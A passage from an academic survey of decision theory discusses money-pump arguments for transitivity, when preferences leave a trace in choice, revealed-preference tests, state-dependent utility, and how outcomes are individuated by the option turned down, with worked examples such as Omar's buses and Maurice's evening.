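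The three planners disagree only when the agent's preferences are intransitive or vary with the menu. The guest's preferences vary with the menu, because the ranking of one glass and two depends on whether having none is still an option. If Omar's preferences are transitive and don't vary with the menu, and he prefers the arcade to the bookshop, all three ways of planning take him north. The dispute about sticking to plans therefore matters mainly for the defence of transitivity, not for the argument about the buses.

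Separability also supports the earlier conclusion that the café matters only through Omar's other preferences. He can't get there from the bus stop on a Saturday, so its place in another decision tree can't affect which bus he should take.

### A pair that nobody can offer

The dean could offer Ruth a choice between any two of the three contracts. Omar can't choose directly between the arcade and the café, because they never open on the same day, but this alone doesn't protect him from being pumped. The short pump involves a direct choice between two outcomes only at the last offer. At the second offer, Ruth was choosing between B and a further offer that would lead to C.

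Suppose that Omar prefers the arcade to the café, the café to the bookshop, and the bookshop to the arcade. A trader reaches him before his employer has decided which of two days he will have off, and the trader can arrange for him to have either one. If Omar refuses every offer, he will go to the bookshop.

1. Pay ten pence and go to the bookshop.
2. Take Saturday off and go to the arcade.
3. Take Sunday off and go to the café.

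Omar would accept the third offer, because he prefers the café to the bookshop. So the second offer is effectively a choice between the arcade and the café, and he would take the arcade. He prefers the bookshop to the arcade even if it costs him ten pence, so he pays. No menu in this tree contains both the arcade and the café, but his preference between them makes a difference to an earlier choice.

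The trader needs a moment at which Omar could still end up in either the café or the arcade. If there could never be one, then in any decision tree without chance events Omar would choose exactly as someone who preferred the café to the arcade but otherwise shared his tastes. That person has a transitive ranking, with the café first, the bookshop second and the arcade last. No finite series of offers can make a planner with transitive preferences pay for what he could have kept, so no such pump would work on Omar either.

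Gustafsson accordingly lists the possibility of the pump among his assumptions, and he discusses a case where metaphysics might rule it out. World A contains many people with very good lives. World A+ contains the same people and a great many others whose lives are barely worth living. World Z contains everyone from A+, all with lives barely worth living, but has more total well-being. Many people prefer A to Z, Z to A+ and A+ to A. A pump for this loop requires that the extra people could come into existence by more than one route through the tree. Some philosophers might hold that a person could exist only through the exact series of causes that produced them, which would make the pump impossible. Gustafsson finds this view no more plausible than the idea that people could die only in the way they actually will. If he is wrong, defending transitivity for this loop requires an argument other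 than a pump.

### Means that never frustrate ends

Ahmed proposes a standard of rationality that permits some loops. In *Rational choice* he looks for requirements that we could persuade people to accept by showing them that they are making a mistake by their own standards. The only such mistake he finds is choosing means that frustrate one's own ends.

To state this exactly, let T be a decision tree and T\* the set of all the outcomes in it. C(T\*) is the set of outcomes that the agent would be prepared to take in a single choice from all of them. C\*(T) is the set of outcomes that the agent might reach by choosing step by step. The agent is rational if and only if, for every tree T,

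C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*)

The test is whether an agent's choices never lead to an outcome she would have rejected at the start. The guest at the party fails this test if she plans by backward induction, because she would have picked one glass from the three possibilities and she ends up with none.

Ahmed's example of a loop that can pass involves money and electric shocks. Someone will accept extra pain for extra money if the cube root of the extra dollars is at least as large as the number of extra volts. Consider three outcomes:

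- nothing at all
- $2 and one volt
- $4 and two volts

The cube root of 2 is about 1.26, which is more than 1, so he prefers $2 to nothing and $4 to $2. The cube root of 4 is about 1.59, which is less than 2, so he prefers nothing to $4. Suppose he first chooses between two menus, one offering nothing or $2 and the other offering $2 or $4. He will end up with $2 from the first or $4 from the second. Either way, he prefers another outcome in the tree to the one he gets. But if he would have been content with either $2 or $4 when choosing from all three outcomes, he has no reason to regret his choices.

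He still has to choose his branches carefully. If one menu offers nothing or $4 and the other offers nothing or $2, he must pick the second, because the first would leave him with nothing. Ahmed proves that when someone's choices among outcomes meet a certain condition, as these do, there is always a way of choosing branches that never leads to a disappointing outcome. The standard still constrains choices, since anyone who would take apples over bananas and apples over cherries must be willing to take apples when all three are on the menu.

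Someone like Ruth can use this standard against the dean. Of all the possible results, she would accept A, B or C, but not A less $20, so she refuses to pay. Ahmed calls this reasoning holistic and thinks nobody could argue her out of it.

Gustafsson replies to a similar rule from Ahmed's earlier work, mainly by arguing that the proof by elimination still applies to people who follow such a rule. He also builds a pump for them. Suppose Ruth will draw lots for the three contracts, with an equal chance of each. The dean offers to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer, for $40, to swap her contract for the one she prefers to it. She would accept any of these swaps, so refusing would leave her with a one-in-three chance of each contract and $40 poorer. Paying leaves her with the same chances and only $20 poorer, so she pays, although she could have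 had those chances for nothing.

Ahmed could answer that Ruth may be happy with the swaps from the start, because whichever contract she draws, she prefers to pay $40 and swap it. But then she has to be content to pay $40 for the same chances she already had, which is a lot to accept in order to defend preferences that run in a loop.

In *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* (2024), Johanna Thoma suggests another way for people whose preferences form a loop to avoid the pump. Option X covers option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and to everything they rank below Y. Contract A covers A less $20, but nothing covers A, B or C. Perhaps, then, people with loops should never let a series of choices end in a covered option, even if this sometimes means choosing against a preference. Anyone choosing from a whole loop at once has to do that anyway, because they always prefer something else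 in the loop to what they pick.

If Ahmed is right, Omar can prefer the arcade to the café and the café to the bookshop, and still rationally take the bus to the bookshop. Ahmed defines a preference as a disposition to take one thing when another is the only alternative. This standard also leaves out Maurice's imagined comparison between mountaineering and an evening at home having turned down only Rome, because Maurice could never face that choice.

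### Frieda's lottery tickets

Thoma's earlier paper, *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), concerns choices that involve chance. The "separability" of its title is a different requirement from decision-tree separability. It says, roughly, that what happens if one event occurs should not affect how you compare two options in case another event occurs instead. Many people violate this requirement when they choose between lotteries with 100 tickets, in an example due to Maurice Allais:

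| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| L | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| M | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| N | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

Thoma's character Frieda prefers L to K and M to N. In each pair, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever lottery she chooses. On the other tickets, K pays the same as M, and L the same as N. So if only the differences between the options mattered, she should prefer either L and N or K and M.

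Suppose Frieda first learns whether her ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, she gets nothing. If it isn't, she chooses between a certain $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. At that point she would take the certain million. Viewed from the start, that is equivalent to choosing N, but at the start she prefers M, so she will pay a small fee to commit herself to M in advance if she can. Whichever ticket comes up, she is worse off by the amount of the fee than if she had kept her money and taken the gamble when the time came.

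Thoma asks whether Frieda cares about uncertain prospects for their own sake or only as a means to outcomes. Suppose she cares about them for their own sake, and her ends at each moment are given by her preferences between the prospects still open to her. Then paying the fee serves her ends at the start, and if she did not pay, taking the certain million would serve her ends later. Neither choice is irrational. But on this view we can no longer criticise someone who loves certainty so much that she takes a safe option that is worse than a risky one whatever happens.

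Suppose instead that Frieda cares about prospects only for the outcomes that they might bring. Paying the fee is then a mistake, because it only loses her money. But she can avoid paying it. If all she wants is money, she can rationally either play safe or gamble within reason, so she does nothing wrong if she takes the gamble at the second stage against her preference at the time. She can then keep her money at the start. She does not have to give up preferring L to K and M to N in either case.

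In response to a later version of this argument, Gustafsson sees no reason why rationality shouldn't require people to do well by both their preferences over the prospects they started with and their preferences over those that remain. Frieda can't do both, and he takes this to show that her preferences are irrational. Thoma's 2018 paper anticipates this suggestion and replies that if both sets of preferences define Frieda's ends, then her ends conflict and she needs to find a compromise between them, as people with conflicting ends often do. Thoma's view seems better, unless there is an independent reason to think that a rational person's ends never conflict.

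Thoma also considers the possibility that Frieda's ends are still given by the prospects she started with, even after she learns that her ticket is not among the first 89. She would then have reason to take the gamble, because it completes the lottery she preferred at the start. The 89 tickets that would have left her with nothing would still bear on what she ought to do, even though she knows that none of them came up.

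## When such a preference leaves no trace in choice

Transitivity requires Omar's preference between the arcade and the café to be consistent with how he ranks each against the bookshop. Someone who watched him every weekend for years might still be unable to tell whether it was. What they could learn depends first on which pairs of places he ever gets to choose between.

### Following the arrows

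Each outcome can be drawn as a point, with a line joining two points if the agent could face a decision between those outcomes, either on a single menu or through later choices. Omar's diagram has one line from the arcade to the bookshop and another from the bookshop to the café. Whenever he chooses strictly between two joined outcomes, the line becomes an arrow pointing to the one he chose.

The arrows fit some transitive ranking exactly when they never form a circle. If a ranking fits, every arrow leads to a higher-ranked outcome, so following arrows can never bring you back to where you started. If there is no circle, following arrows from any outcome must eventually bring you to one that no arrow leads away from, because there are finitely many outcomes and you can't return to any of them. That outcome goes at the top of a list. Erasing it from the diagram and repeating the process, with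 each new outcome placed below the last, gives a ranking of every outcome that agrees with every arrow.

Omar's two lines don't form a loop, so his arrows can't form a circle. All four combinations of his choices fit some transitive ranking, so no choice of his could show that he had violated transitivity. Suppose he chooses the arcade over the bookshop on Saturdays and the bookshop over the café on Sundays. An observer who assumes that he is transitive can infer that he prefers the arcade to the café. If he then says that the café is much nicer than the arcade, he has violated transitivity, but only the remark reveals it. If he goes to the bookshop on both days, or on neither, the observer can't infer which of the other two he prefers.

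Adding places can change this. Suppose that a museum opens on both days. Omar now has five pairs to choose between, so his choices can go 32 ways. The three Saturday pairs can go eight ways, two of which form a circle. These pairs include the bookshop and the museum. Of the four ways he can then choose between the café and each of those two, one forms a circle. So 18 of the 32 patterns (6 times 3) fit a transitive ranking and 14 don't. Every pattern that fails includes a circle of three places that Omar does choose between, so the inconsistency can be found without asking him about the arcade and the café.

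Economists meet a similar limit when they study shopping. They usually assume that if a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she prefers the one she bought. *Transitivity of preferences* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock) builds on the result that purchases fit the maximisation of some utility function exactly when these preferences contain no cycle. With only two goods, any cycle includes two baskets that the shopper chose over each other on different days. So if she never reverses a choice between two baskets, her purchases cannot contradict transitivity.

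With three goods it can. Suppose a shopper spends £6 a day at these prices:

| Day | Apple | Loaf | Cheese | She buys | She could have afforded | She couldn't have afforded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | £3 | three loaves | three apples | three cheeses |
| Tuesday | £3 | £1 | £2 | three cheeses | three loaves | three apples |
| Wednesday | £2 | £3 | £1 | three apples | three cheeses | three loaves |

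She has chosen loaves over apples, cheeses over loaves and apples over cheeses. These choices form a cycle, although she has never reversed her choice between any two baskets.

Cherchye and colleagues work out when this can happen. They divide each day's prices by what the shopper spent that day, then compare the adjusted prices for every set of three days. If some weighted average of two days' prices is at least as high as the third day's for every good, or at least as low for every good, those three days cannot produce such a cycle. If this holds for every set of three days, transitivity adds nothing testable. The prices above fail the condition. For example, in any weighted average of Tuesday's and Wednesday's prices, apples are more expensive than on Monday and cheese is cheaper. An economist can check the condition before seeing any purchases, because it depends on what the shopper could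 afford, not on what she likes.

### When the odds stay the same

Chance can connect outcomes that no menu contains together. Write P(o|a) for the probability of outcome o if the agent takes option a, and u(o) for the utility of that outcome. The expected utility of a is the sum of P(o|a)u(o) over all the outcomes. Subtracting the same sum for another option b gives

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ [P(o|a) − P(o|b)] · u(o)

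An outcome that is equally likely under both options drops out, however much the agent cares about it.

Ines's red raffle ticket makes the trip 40 percentage points more likely than the blue one does, so the tickets differ in expected utility by 0.4 × [u(trip) − u(bicycle)]. If both tickets had the same odds, this difference would be zero, and her preference between the prizes would not affect her choice of ticket.

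Chance also makes the strength of preferences matter. Suppose the arcade is worth 9 to Omar, the bookshop 6 and the café 2. He can choose either a guaranteed trip to the bookshop or a gamble with an even chance of the arcade or the café. The gamble is worth 5.5, so he should choose the bookshop. If the café were worth 4, his ranking would be the same, but the gamble would be worth 6.5 and he should take it.

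Ines's hope for rain yesterday needs a further assumption, because a full outcome includes both the weather and whatever she does today. Suppose that her utility is a sum of two parts, one for yesterday's weather and one for everything else. If the probability of rain is p whatever she does, then every option's expected utility includes the same amount for the weather:

p · h(wet) + (1 − p) · h(dry)

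Here h is the value that she places on each kind of yesterday. This amount cancels, so two gardeners with opposite hopes and otherwise identical beliefs and tastes should do the same thing with the hose. (Some choices are correlated with things they can't cause, which raises a separate question about the probabilities.)

However, the outcome a person hopes for may affect how much they value money, rather than adding a separate amount to their utility. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She would value extra money more if he recovered. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. If it is worth 81 times as much to her when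 he recovers, she must think he has a 10% chance.

Tsakas suggests finding out which by asking her about something she doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose her husband was in a trial where he had a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug and otherwise received a placebo. Suppose also that we learn from suitable bets that she thinks it 80% likely he got the drug if he recovers, and 40% likely if he doesn't. These figures average out at 50% only if she gives him a 25% chance of recovery overall. She must then give him a 10% chance of recovering if he got the placebo, which was her estimate before anyone mentioned a drug.

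This method reveals her belief and how much more a dollar is worth to her if he recovers, but not how much she wants him to recover. Adding any fixed amount to the utility of every outcome in which he recovers doesn't change her choices among bets and insurance policies, so those choices are consistent with her wanting his recovery more than anything else or not caring about it at all.

The cancelling also depends on people maximising expected utility. Suppose Ines knows only that the chance of rain yesterday was between 20% and 80%, and she judges each option by its lowest expected utility in that range. She can take a bet worth 4 if it rained and nothing if it didn't, or a sure gain of 1. If she doesn't mind what the weather was, the bet scores only 0.8, so she takes the sure gain. Now suppose she hoped for a dry day, which is worth 10 to her. Both options are then worst at an 80% chance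 of rain, where the bet scores 5.2 and the sure gain scores 3. She should take the bet, which pays out when she is disappointed. Her hope has changed her choice, although she can't affect yesterday's weather and her beliefs about it are the same.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that choices can sometimes separate a person's beliefs from utilities that vary with the circumstances, even if she cannot influence those circumstances. Dreze and Rustichini held the common view that such influence is necessary. Baccelli replies that an agent who follows a cautious rule like this one can in effect use different probabilities for different options, which can provide enough information to identify her beliefs. His argument needs some restrictive assumptions, and he accepts that under them choices still cannot identify the beliefs of people who maximise expected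 utility.

### Tom sweeps the stairs

Other people's choices are often as far out of our control as the weather. Petra and Tom live on the same landing, and every Saturday each decides whether to sweep the stairs without knowing what the other will do. Petra likes clean stairs and dislikes sweeping. The outcomes are worth this much to her:

| | Tom sweeps | Tom doesn't sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Petra sweeps | 3 | 0 |
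| Petra doesn't sweep | 4 | 1 |

Whatever Tom does, Petra does better by 1 if she leaves the broom in the cupboard. She also hopes that he sweeps. Now suppose that Tom sings while he sweeps, and that Petra finds this so unpleasant that it takes 5 from both numbers in the left column:

| | Tom sweeps and sings | Tom doesn't sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Petra sweeps | −2 | 0 |
| Petra doesn't sweep | −1 | 1 |

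She is still better off by 1 if she doesn't sweep, whatever Tom does. But now she hopes that he doesn't sweep either. If she thinks he will sweep with probability q, the singing lowers the expected utility of both her options by 5q, so it cancels out when she compares them.

Suppose, however, that Petra could choose, before moving in, between this flat and an identical one across town, where the neighbour never sweeps. She knows Tom always sweeps, and she can predict that she won't sweep in either place. If Tom is silent, she compares 4 with 1 and moves in next to him. If he sings, she compares −1 with 1 and moves across town. Her preference about what a neighbour does has reversed her earlier choice. If the council had assigned her the flat next to Tom, the preference would have made no difference to what she did there.

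Petra's preference would also make a difference to her choice if Tom responded to her. Suppose he looks at the stairs first and sweeps only if she has done her share. If he is silent, sweeping gets her 3 and not sweeping gets her 1, so she sweeps. If he sings, sweeping gets her −2, so she doesn't. In this version she can affect whether Tom sweeps, so her preference is no longer about something outside her control.

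Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, treat this kind of preference in general. They draw a game as a diagram in which a line joins two outcomes if a single player could move between them by changing strategy, and label each line with what that player would gain. The line between Tom sweeping and Tom not sweeping is labelled only with Tom's gain. Petra's feelings about whether Tom sweeps don't appear anywhere in the diagram, yet the diagram is enough to find the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player would gain by deviating alone.

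Shifting the payoffs can remove such feelings from them. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses normalised games, in which each player's payoffs sum to zero across that player's own options for any fixed choice by the others. Petra's 3 and 4 become −½ and ½, and so do her −2 and −1. The game with the singing and the game without it are identical once normalised.

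The feelings matter a great deal to how well off people end up. Suppose that Tom's payoffs mirror Petra's. Without any singing, neither of them sweeps, and each gets 1 although they could both have had 3. Now suppose that each sings while sweeping and can't stand the other's voice. Again neither sweeps and each gets 1, but this is now the best result that either could have. The stairs are equally dirty in both cases, but only in the first could both neighbours have done better. Candogan and colleagues prove that one can always adjust this part of the payoffs so that a game's equilibria are exactly the outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. So an economist can ignore what people feel about each other's sweeping when predicting whether they will sweep, but not when judging whether the arrangement is good for them.

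### What Barbara would have done

People care about what others would have done, as well as what they do. In an example from Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, a discussion with a friend called Barbara has become tense. The other person can stay, leave calmly or leave and slam the door. Barbara will either shout or keep her voice down if the other person stays, but once they have left she has no move to make. Still, someone who is leaving might want to slam the door if Barbara would have shouted, and to close it quietly if she wouldn't have. Perea starts with these utilities:

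| | Barbara would shout | Barbara wouldn't shout |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 |
| Leave and slam the door | 3 | 2 |
| Leave calmly | 5 | 4 |

The person leaving seems to care what Barbara would have done, since slamming the door is worth 3 in the left-hand column and 2 in the right-hand one, but nobody could tell from their choices whether they do. Adding 1 to every number in the right-hand column makes slamming worth 3 in both columns and leaving calmly worth 5 in both. This raises all three options by the same amount, so it affects no choice.

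Perea then replaces the 3 with a 6. Slamming the door is now better than leaving calmly if Barbara would have shouted (6 against 5), and worse if she wouldn't have (2 against 4). The person should therefore slam the door if they think it more than two-thirds likely that she would have shouted. Adding a constant to a column can't remove this pattern, because the better option differs between the columns. So a preference about a move that nobody makes can affect what someone does, provided that it changes the value of one option more than another.

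At the door, the remaining options are the same whatever Barbara would have done. Decision-tree separability therefore rules out this behaviour if outcomes include only what actually happens. Perea's framework permits it by letting outcomes include what Barbara would have done, much as Maurice counts the trip he turned down as part of his outcome.

Perea's main result concerns two versions of the idea that people care only about outcomes. In the weaker version, a player's preference between two strategies depends only on how likely each strategy makes each outcome. In the stronger version, which game theorists usually assume, a player assigns a single utility number to each outcome and compares strategies by expected utility. Anyone who satisfies the stronger condition also satisfies the weaker one, but Perea constructs a three-player game in which a player can satisfy the weaker condition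 without satisfying the stronger one.

Two of the endings in that game, X and Y, differ only in what the third player does, so the first player never chooses between them. The first player can compare each with a third ending, V, and is indifferent both times, which suggests indifference between X and Y. But this player also prefers X to a fourth ending, W, and W to Y, so the preferences among endings are intransitive. Yet for any belief about what the others will do, the player ranks the available strategies transitively and satisfies the weaker condition.

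If rationality requires only a transitive ranking of strategies, this player has done nothing wrong. Someone who thinks that transitivity applies to endings as well has to explain why, and can't point to any single decision in the game that goes badly. According to Perea, the stronger condition adds a requirement that the strengths of the player's preferences for X over V and for V over Y have the same sum whichever ending takes the place of V. The weaker condition requires this only within each pair of strategies considered separately.

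Assuming that the player maximises expected utility and that no strategy is at least as good as another whatever the others do, and sometimes better, Perea proves that the two conditions coincide in three kinds of game:

- games in which the player has only two strategies
- games in which everyone sees all earlier moves
- two-player games in which nobody forgets what they did or knew

The proof uses a diagram that draws a line between two combinations of the other players' strategies when at least one of the player's strategies leads to the same ending under both. The strengths can fail to add up only where these lines form a loop. If there is no loop, the player's choices cannot contradict anything, as with Omar's weekends.

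### Decisions nobody faces

Petra's dislike of singing had no effect when the council assigned her flat, but it would have had one if she had chosen the flat herself. The claim called Earlier choice in the first section requires only that a preference matter in some decision tree, so a preference can meet that requirement without ever affecting anything in a person's life.

*Three Approaches to Defining "Existence" or "Non-Use" Value under Certainty* (Hanemann 1993) discusses such preferences about the environment. Suppose someone's utility is her spending multiplied by the number of wild rivers in the country. An extra river makes every basket of shopping better by the same proportion, so it never changes what she buys. But she would give up as much as half her income to double the number of rivers. Hanemann concludes that we can't infer such a preference from ordinary market data and need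 a "real or simulated" market in the thing itself. A referendum on whether to pay for a new nature reserve would be enough for her preference to affect her choice.

The woman with the paralysed husband is in a similar position. Her wish for his recovery doesn't affect which insurance she buys, but it would affect whether she paid for a treatment that improved his chances. In general, if people maximise expected utility, a preference between two outcomes will affect some decision as long as some possible option would make one outcome more likely and the other less likely, with everything else the same.

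A preference can affect an earlier choice even if the preferred outcome could never be offered as an option. Suppose Ines wants rain to have fallen on her garden without anybody arranging it. If she were offered the choice of whether it rained, the rain would be her doing, which isn't what she wants. But years ago she might have been choosing between a garden in a wet county and a similar one in a dry county. Buying the one in the wet county would have made rain on any given day more likely without making it any less natural, so her preference could have affected that choice.

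Philosophers and economists often rely on decisions that nobody will face, as Gustafsson does when he calls a loop in someone's preferences irrational even if nobody could actually exploit that person. *State-Dependent Utilities* introduces "a new hypothetical kind of act" to separate people's beliefs from utilities that vary with the circumstances. In another paper on that problem, Baccelli argues that any complete solution must allow preferences to "extend beyond choices".

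Whether Earlier choice holds for Ines's slight preference that an even number of raindrops fell yesterday depends on how far such imagined choices may depart from real ones. No gardener has ever had an option that made an even number more likely than an odd one, but we can imagine a being that controls exactly how many drops fall and lets Ines choose between even and odd. If that choice counts, Earlier choice holds for her preference, though only because of an offer that nobody will ever receive. Otherwise, her preference is a counterexample. Even a being with that much power could not offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and the innocent kind of evening at home.

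## Outcomes described by the option turned down

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out Maurice's ordinary reasons for the three preferences that seemed to form a loop. Cities bore him, so he would rather stay at home than visit Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather visit Rome than climb. But he would rather be frightened than cowardly, so he would rather climb than stay at home. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't trouble him, because he considers it cultured.

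Splitting home in two turned his loop into a straight line. If we call home with Rome turned down the innocent home, and home with mountaineering turned down the cowardly home, the line runs:

innocent home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ cowardly home

Good manners can produce the same pattern. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, which Mamou discusses, a friend lets you choose between two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, you politely take the small one. Your choices seem to form a loop, but they don't if taking the big apple and leaving an orange is a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving a small one.

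### What the split does to transitivity

Before the split, there are eight possible patterns of strict preference among home, Rome and mountaineering. Two of them, Maurice's preferences and their reverse, are loops.

After the split, Maurice's three menus are between innocent home and Rome, between Rome and mountaineering, and between mountaineering and cowardly home. A diagram of these pairs has no loop, so each of the eight patterns of choice fits some transitive ranking, as with Omar's weekends.

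Larger sets of options give the same result. Four options make six pairs and 64 possible patterns of choice, of which only 24 are transitive. But if we split every option according to what the person turned down to get it, no two pairs have an outcome in common, and all 64 patterns are compatible with transitivity.

Maurice's split at least has a sensible motive. Filipović's example of an investor called Herb doesn't. Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only objective is a high return. But he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, while Fiat strikes him as a good buy next to Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If Maurice may split home, it seems that Herb may split Fiat:

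Fiat (Renault turned down) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat (Volkswagen turned down)

### Broome's argument against moderate Humeans

Broome calls this the emptiness problem. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, he uses it against moderate Humeanism. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If people may split outcomes however they like, they can remove any loop, so transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.
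2. Transitivity can rule something out only if some splits make no difference. Either the supposedly different outcomes are really one outcome, or reason requires people to be indifferent between them.
3. Each of these rules implies that someone cannot rationally prefer one particular thing to another, whatever else they prefer.
4. Humeans deny that reason ever forbids a single preference in this way, so they cannot accept either rule.
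5. Humeans must therefore concede that rationality does not constrain practical preferences.

Suppose the second rule in step 2 held, so that reason required Maurice to be indifferent between the two homes. He prefers the innocent home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the cowardly home, so by transitivity he prefers the innocent home to the cowardly one. But the rule forbids that preference, so he still has to give up one of the other three, even though we have agreed that the two homes are different outcomes.

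If the argument succeeds, moderate Humeans end up close to extreme Humeans, who accept any pattern of preferences. Broome thinks we should reject Humeanism instead. On his view, people may treat two outcomes differently only if there is a "justifier", a difference that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A justifier has to affect how good the outcome is. If it really would be cowardly for Maurice to stay at home after turning down mountaineering, he has a justifier.

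Filipović, developing a worry from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, doubts that we can tell what counts as a justifier. Suppose that cowardice is irrelevant, but Maurice knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for doing so after turning down a real one. Filipović thinks we can't say whether Maurice may distinguish the outcomes until we know whether the silliness makes the evening worse, and we can't know that until we can say whether he may distinguish them.

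This example seems easier than Filipović allows. Feeling silly makes an evening less pleasant, and nearly any account of what makes an evening good will count that. But Filipović is right that the example leads to a harder question about Herb. His hatred of the Fiat shares would also be unpleasant if it kept bothering him after he bought them. Broome would then have to say which feelings count and which don't, and such a list goes well beyond consistency.

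In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same only when reason requires indifference between them. Broome's rule treats them as the same whenever it would be irrational to prefer either to the other. Gustafsson points out that some outcomes might be so unlike each other that reason requires us to have neither a preference nor indifference between them. Broome's rule would still treat these as the same outcome.

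He needs some such limit to defend his money pumps. Without one, Ruth could say that she prefers contract A less $20 to contract B, but not when she could have kept A for free. She would then refuse to pay the $20, and the dean's money pump would fail.

The coffee drinker is a difficult case for Gustafsson's rule. If reason requires indifference between cups that taste the same, the rule counts one lump of sugar as the same outcome as two, and two as the same as three, although one and three taste different. Gustafsson answers that you can tell one lump from two indirectly, because the cup with one tastes different from the cup with three, while the cup with two does not. This solves the problem, but the rule is no more acceptable to a Humean than Broome's, because both rules rely on reason requiring indifference between particular things.

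### What Dreier asks Maurice to imagine

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, hopes that decision theory can play a large part in a Humean account of practical rationality. He replies to Broome that Maurice may treat home as two different outcomes, depending on the option he turned down, without making transitivity empty, because transitivity also applies to preferences that Maurice can't act on.

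Maurice now has four outcomes, which make six pairs. His choices settle three of the pairs, and transitivity then requires three more preferences:

- the innocent home over mountaineering
- Rome over the cowardly home
- the innocent home over the cowardly home

The first of these is the non-practical preference that Dreier uses as a test. Maurice can never face the choice, but he can make it hypothetically. He imagines an evening at home after turning down Rome, keeps that description fixed, and asks himself whether he would like it more than mountaineering. In effect, he takes the cowardice out of the comparison. (Whether having a preference just is being disposed to make such choices is a further question.)

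If Maurice would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences violate transitivity despite the split. Dreier would also want to know why he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. If Maurice hadn't noticed the loop, or had noticed it but didn't care how the two options were related, Dreier would call his preferences irrational. So two people can make the same choice from every pair of options even though only one of them is rational.

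Maurice's three remaining preferences could go eight ways, and Dreier's requirement permits only one, because the other seven are not transitive. The same is true of someone who makes the opposite choice from every menu. For each of the six patterns of choice that never formed a loop, either three or five of the eight ways are transitive. Describing outcomes by the option turned down makes the two loops permissible, but people who have them are less free than anyone else in what they prefer in imagination.

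Maurice's cousin Odile also thinks it cowardly to stay at home when she could have gone mountaineering. She prefers home to Rome, mountaineering to Rome, and mountaineering to home. Five transitive rankings fit her choices. Two of them place the innocent home, where she stays home after turning down only Rome, above mountaineering, and three place it below. So transitivity determines which of these two Maurice must prefer, but allows Odile to prefer either.

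Maurice's preference for Rome over a cowardly stay at home is easier to act on than it looks. Suppose someone offers him home, Rome and mountaineering all at once. Staying at home would then be cowardly, because he would be turning down mountaineering as well as Rome. He prefers Rome to both mountaineering and the cowardly stay at home, so he should go to Rome. His original loop of preferences did not determine which of the three he should choose.

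This also lets us check his story. If he stayed at home when offered all three, we would have reason to doubt that cowardice bothered him. We can't check Herb's story this way, because hating Fiat next to Volkswagen and liking it next to Renault doesn't determine what he should do when a broker offers all three.

### Mauricette, Alanis and Herb

Mamou argues that the preference Dreier asks about is neither necessary nor sufficient for Maurice's choices to be rational. The first counterexample is Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing in the mountains and loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. Nothing in this story suggests that she prefers the innocent home to the mountains, yet her choices make sense.

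They do make sense, but Mauricette should split Rome and leave home as it is:

Rome (mountains turned down) ≻ mountains ≻ home ≻ Rome (home turned down)

Transitivity requires her to prefer the version of Rome at the top of this list to home. That is also a non-practical preference, and her story supports it, because she likes Rome without homesickness best. Her case shows that the question that suited Maurice doesn't suit everyone, so we first have to find out which outcomes a person distinguishes.

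Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she would also prefer the innocent home to mountaineering. She is relieved to stay at home when she could have been homesick in Rome, and she enjoys that relief more than skiing. She gives the answer that Dreier wanted from Maurice, but Mamou thinks this doesn't justify her choices, because their real source is what happens to her in Rome.

One right answer is not enough, but transitivity also constrains Alanis's other answers. If she added that she was indifferent between the two homes, she would prefer the innocent home to mountaineering, mountaineering to the cowardly home, and neither home to the other, which violates transitivity. If she says instead that the relief makes one home better than the other, her preferences are consistent, and it is hard to see what further justification she needs.

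Mamou anticipates that Dreier might extend the test to all such preferences, and objects that this asks too much, because Maurice would have to examine many comparisons he will never face before he could call himself rational. If we split ten options by what the person turned down, we get 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs, of which only 45 are choices from the original two-option menus. But a person can satisfy a requirement without checking that they do. Most people's beliefs about their friends' heights are transitive, though few have checked every pair.

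Filipović accepts that people can find out what their non-practical preferences are. Leonard Savage's standard theory already relies on something similar, because it requires people to rank acts that have the same result whatever happens, and hardly any real act is like that. Filipović objects that Herb can pass Dreier's test. He only has to prefer Fiat with Renault turned down over both Volkswagen and Fiat with Volkswagen turned down. These preferences don't make his buying any less circular, and the same method works for every loop.

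Whether Herb passes Dreier's test depends on what he cares about. Filipović says that Herb wants only a high return. A Fiat share pays the same whichever share he turned down to get it, so the two Fiats don't differ in anything that matters to him. A description of everything he cares about would include Fiat only once, and his loop would remain. To pass, Herb has to care about the pairing for its own sake, enough to give up some money to avoid holding Fiat shares that he chose over Volkswagen's. That would be a very strange thing to care about, but Humeans already allow people to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

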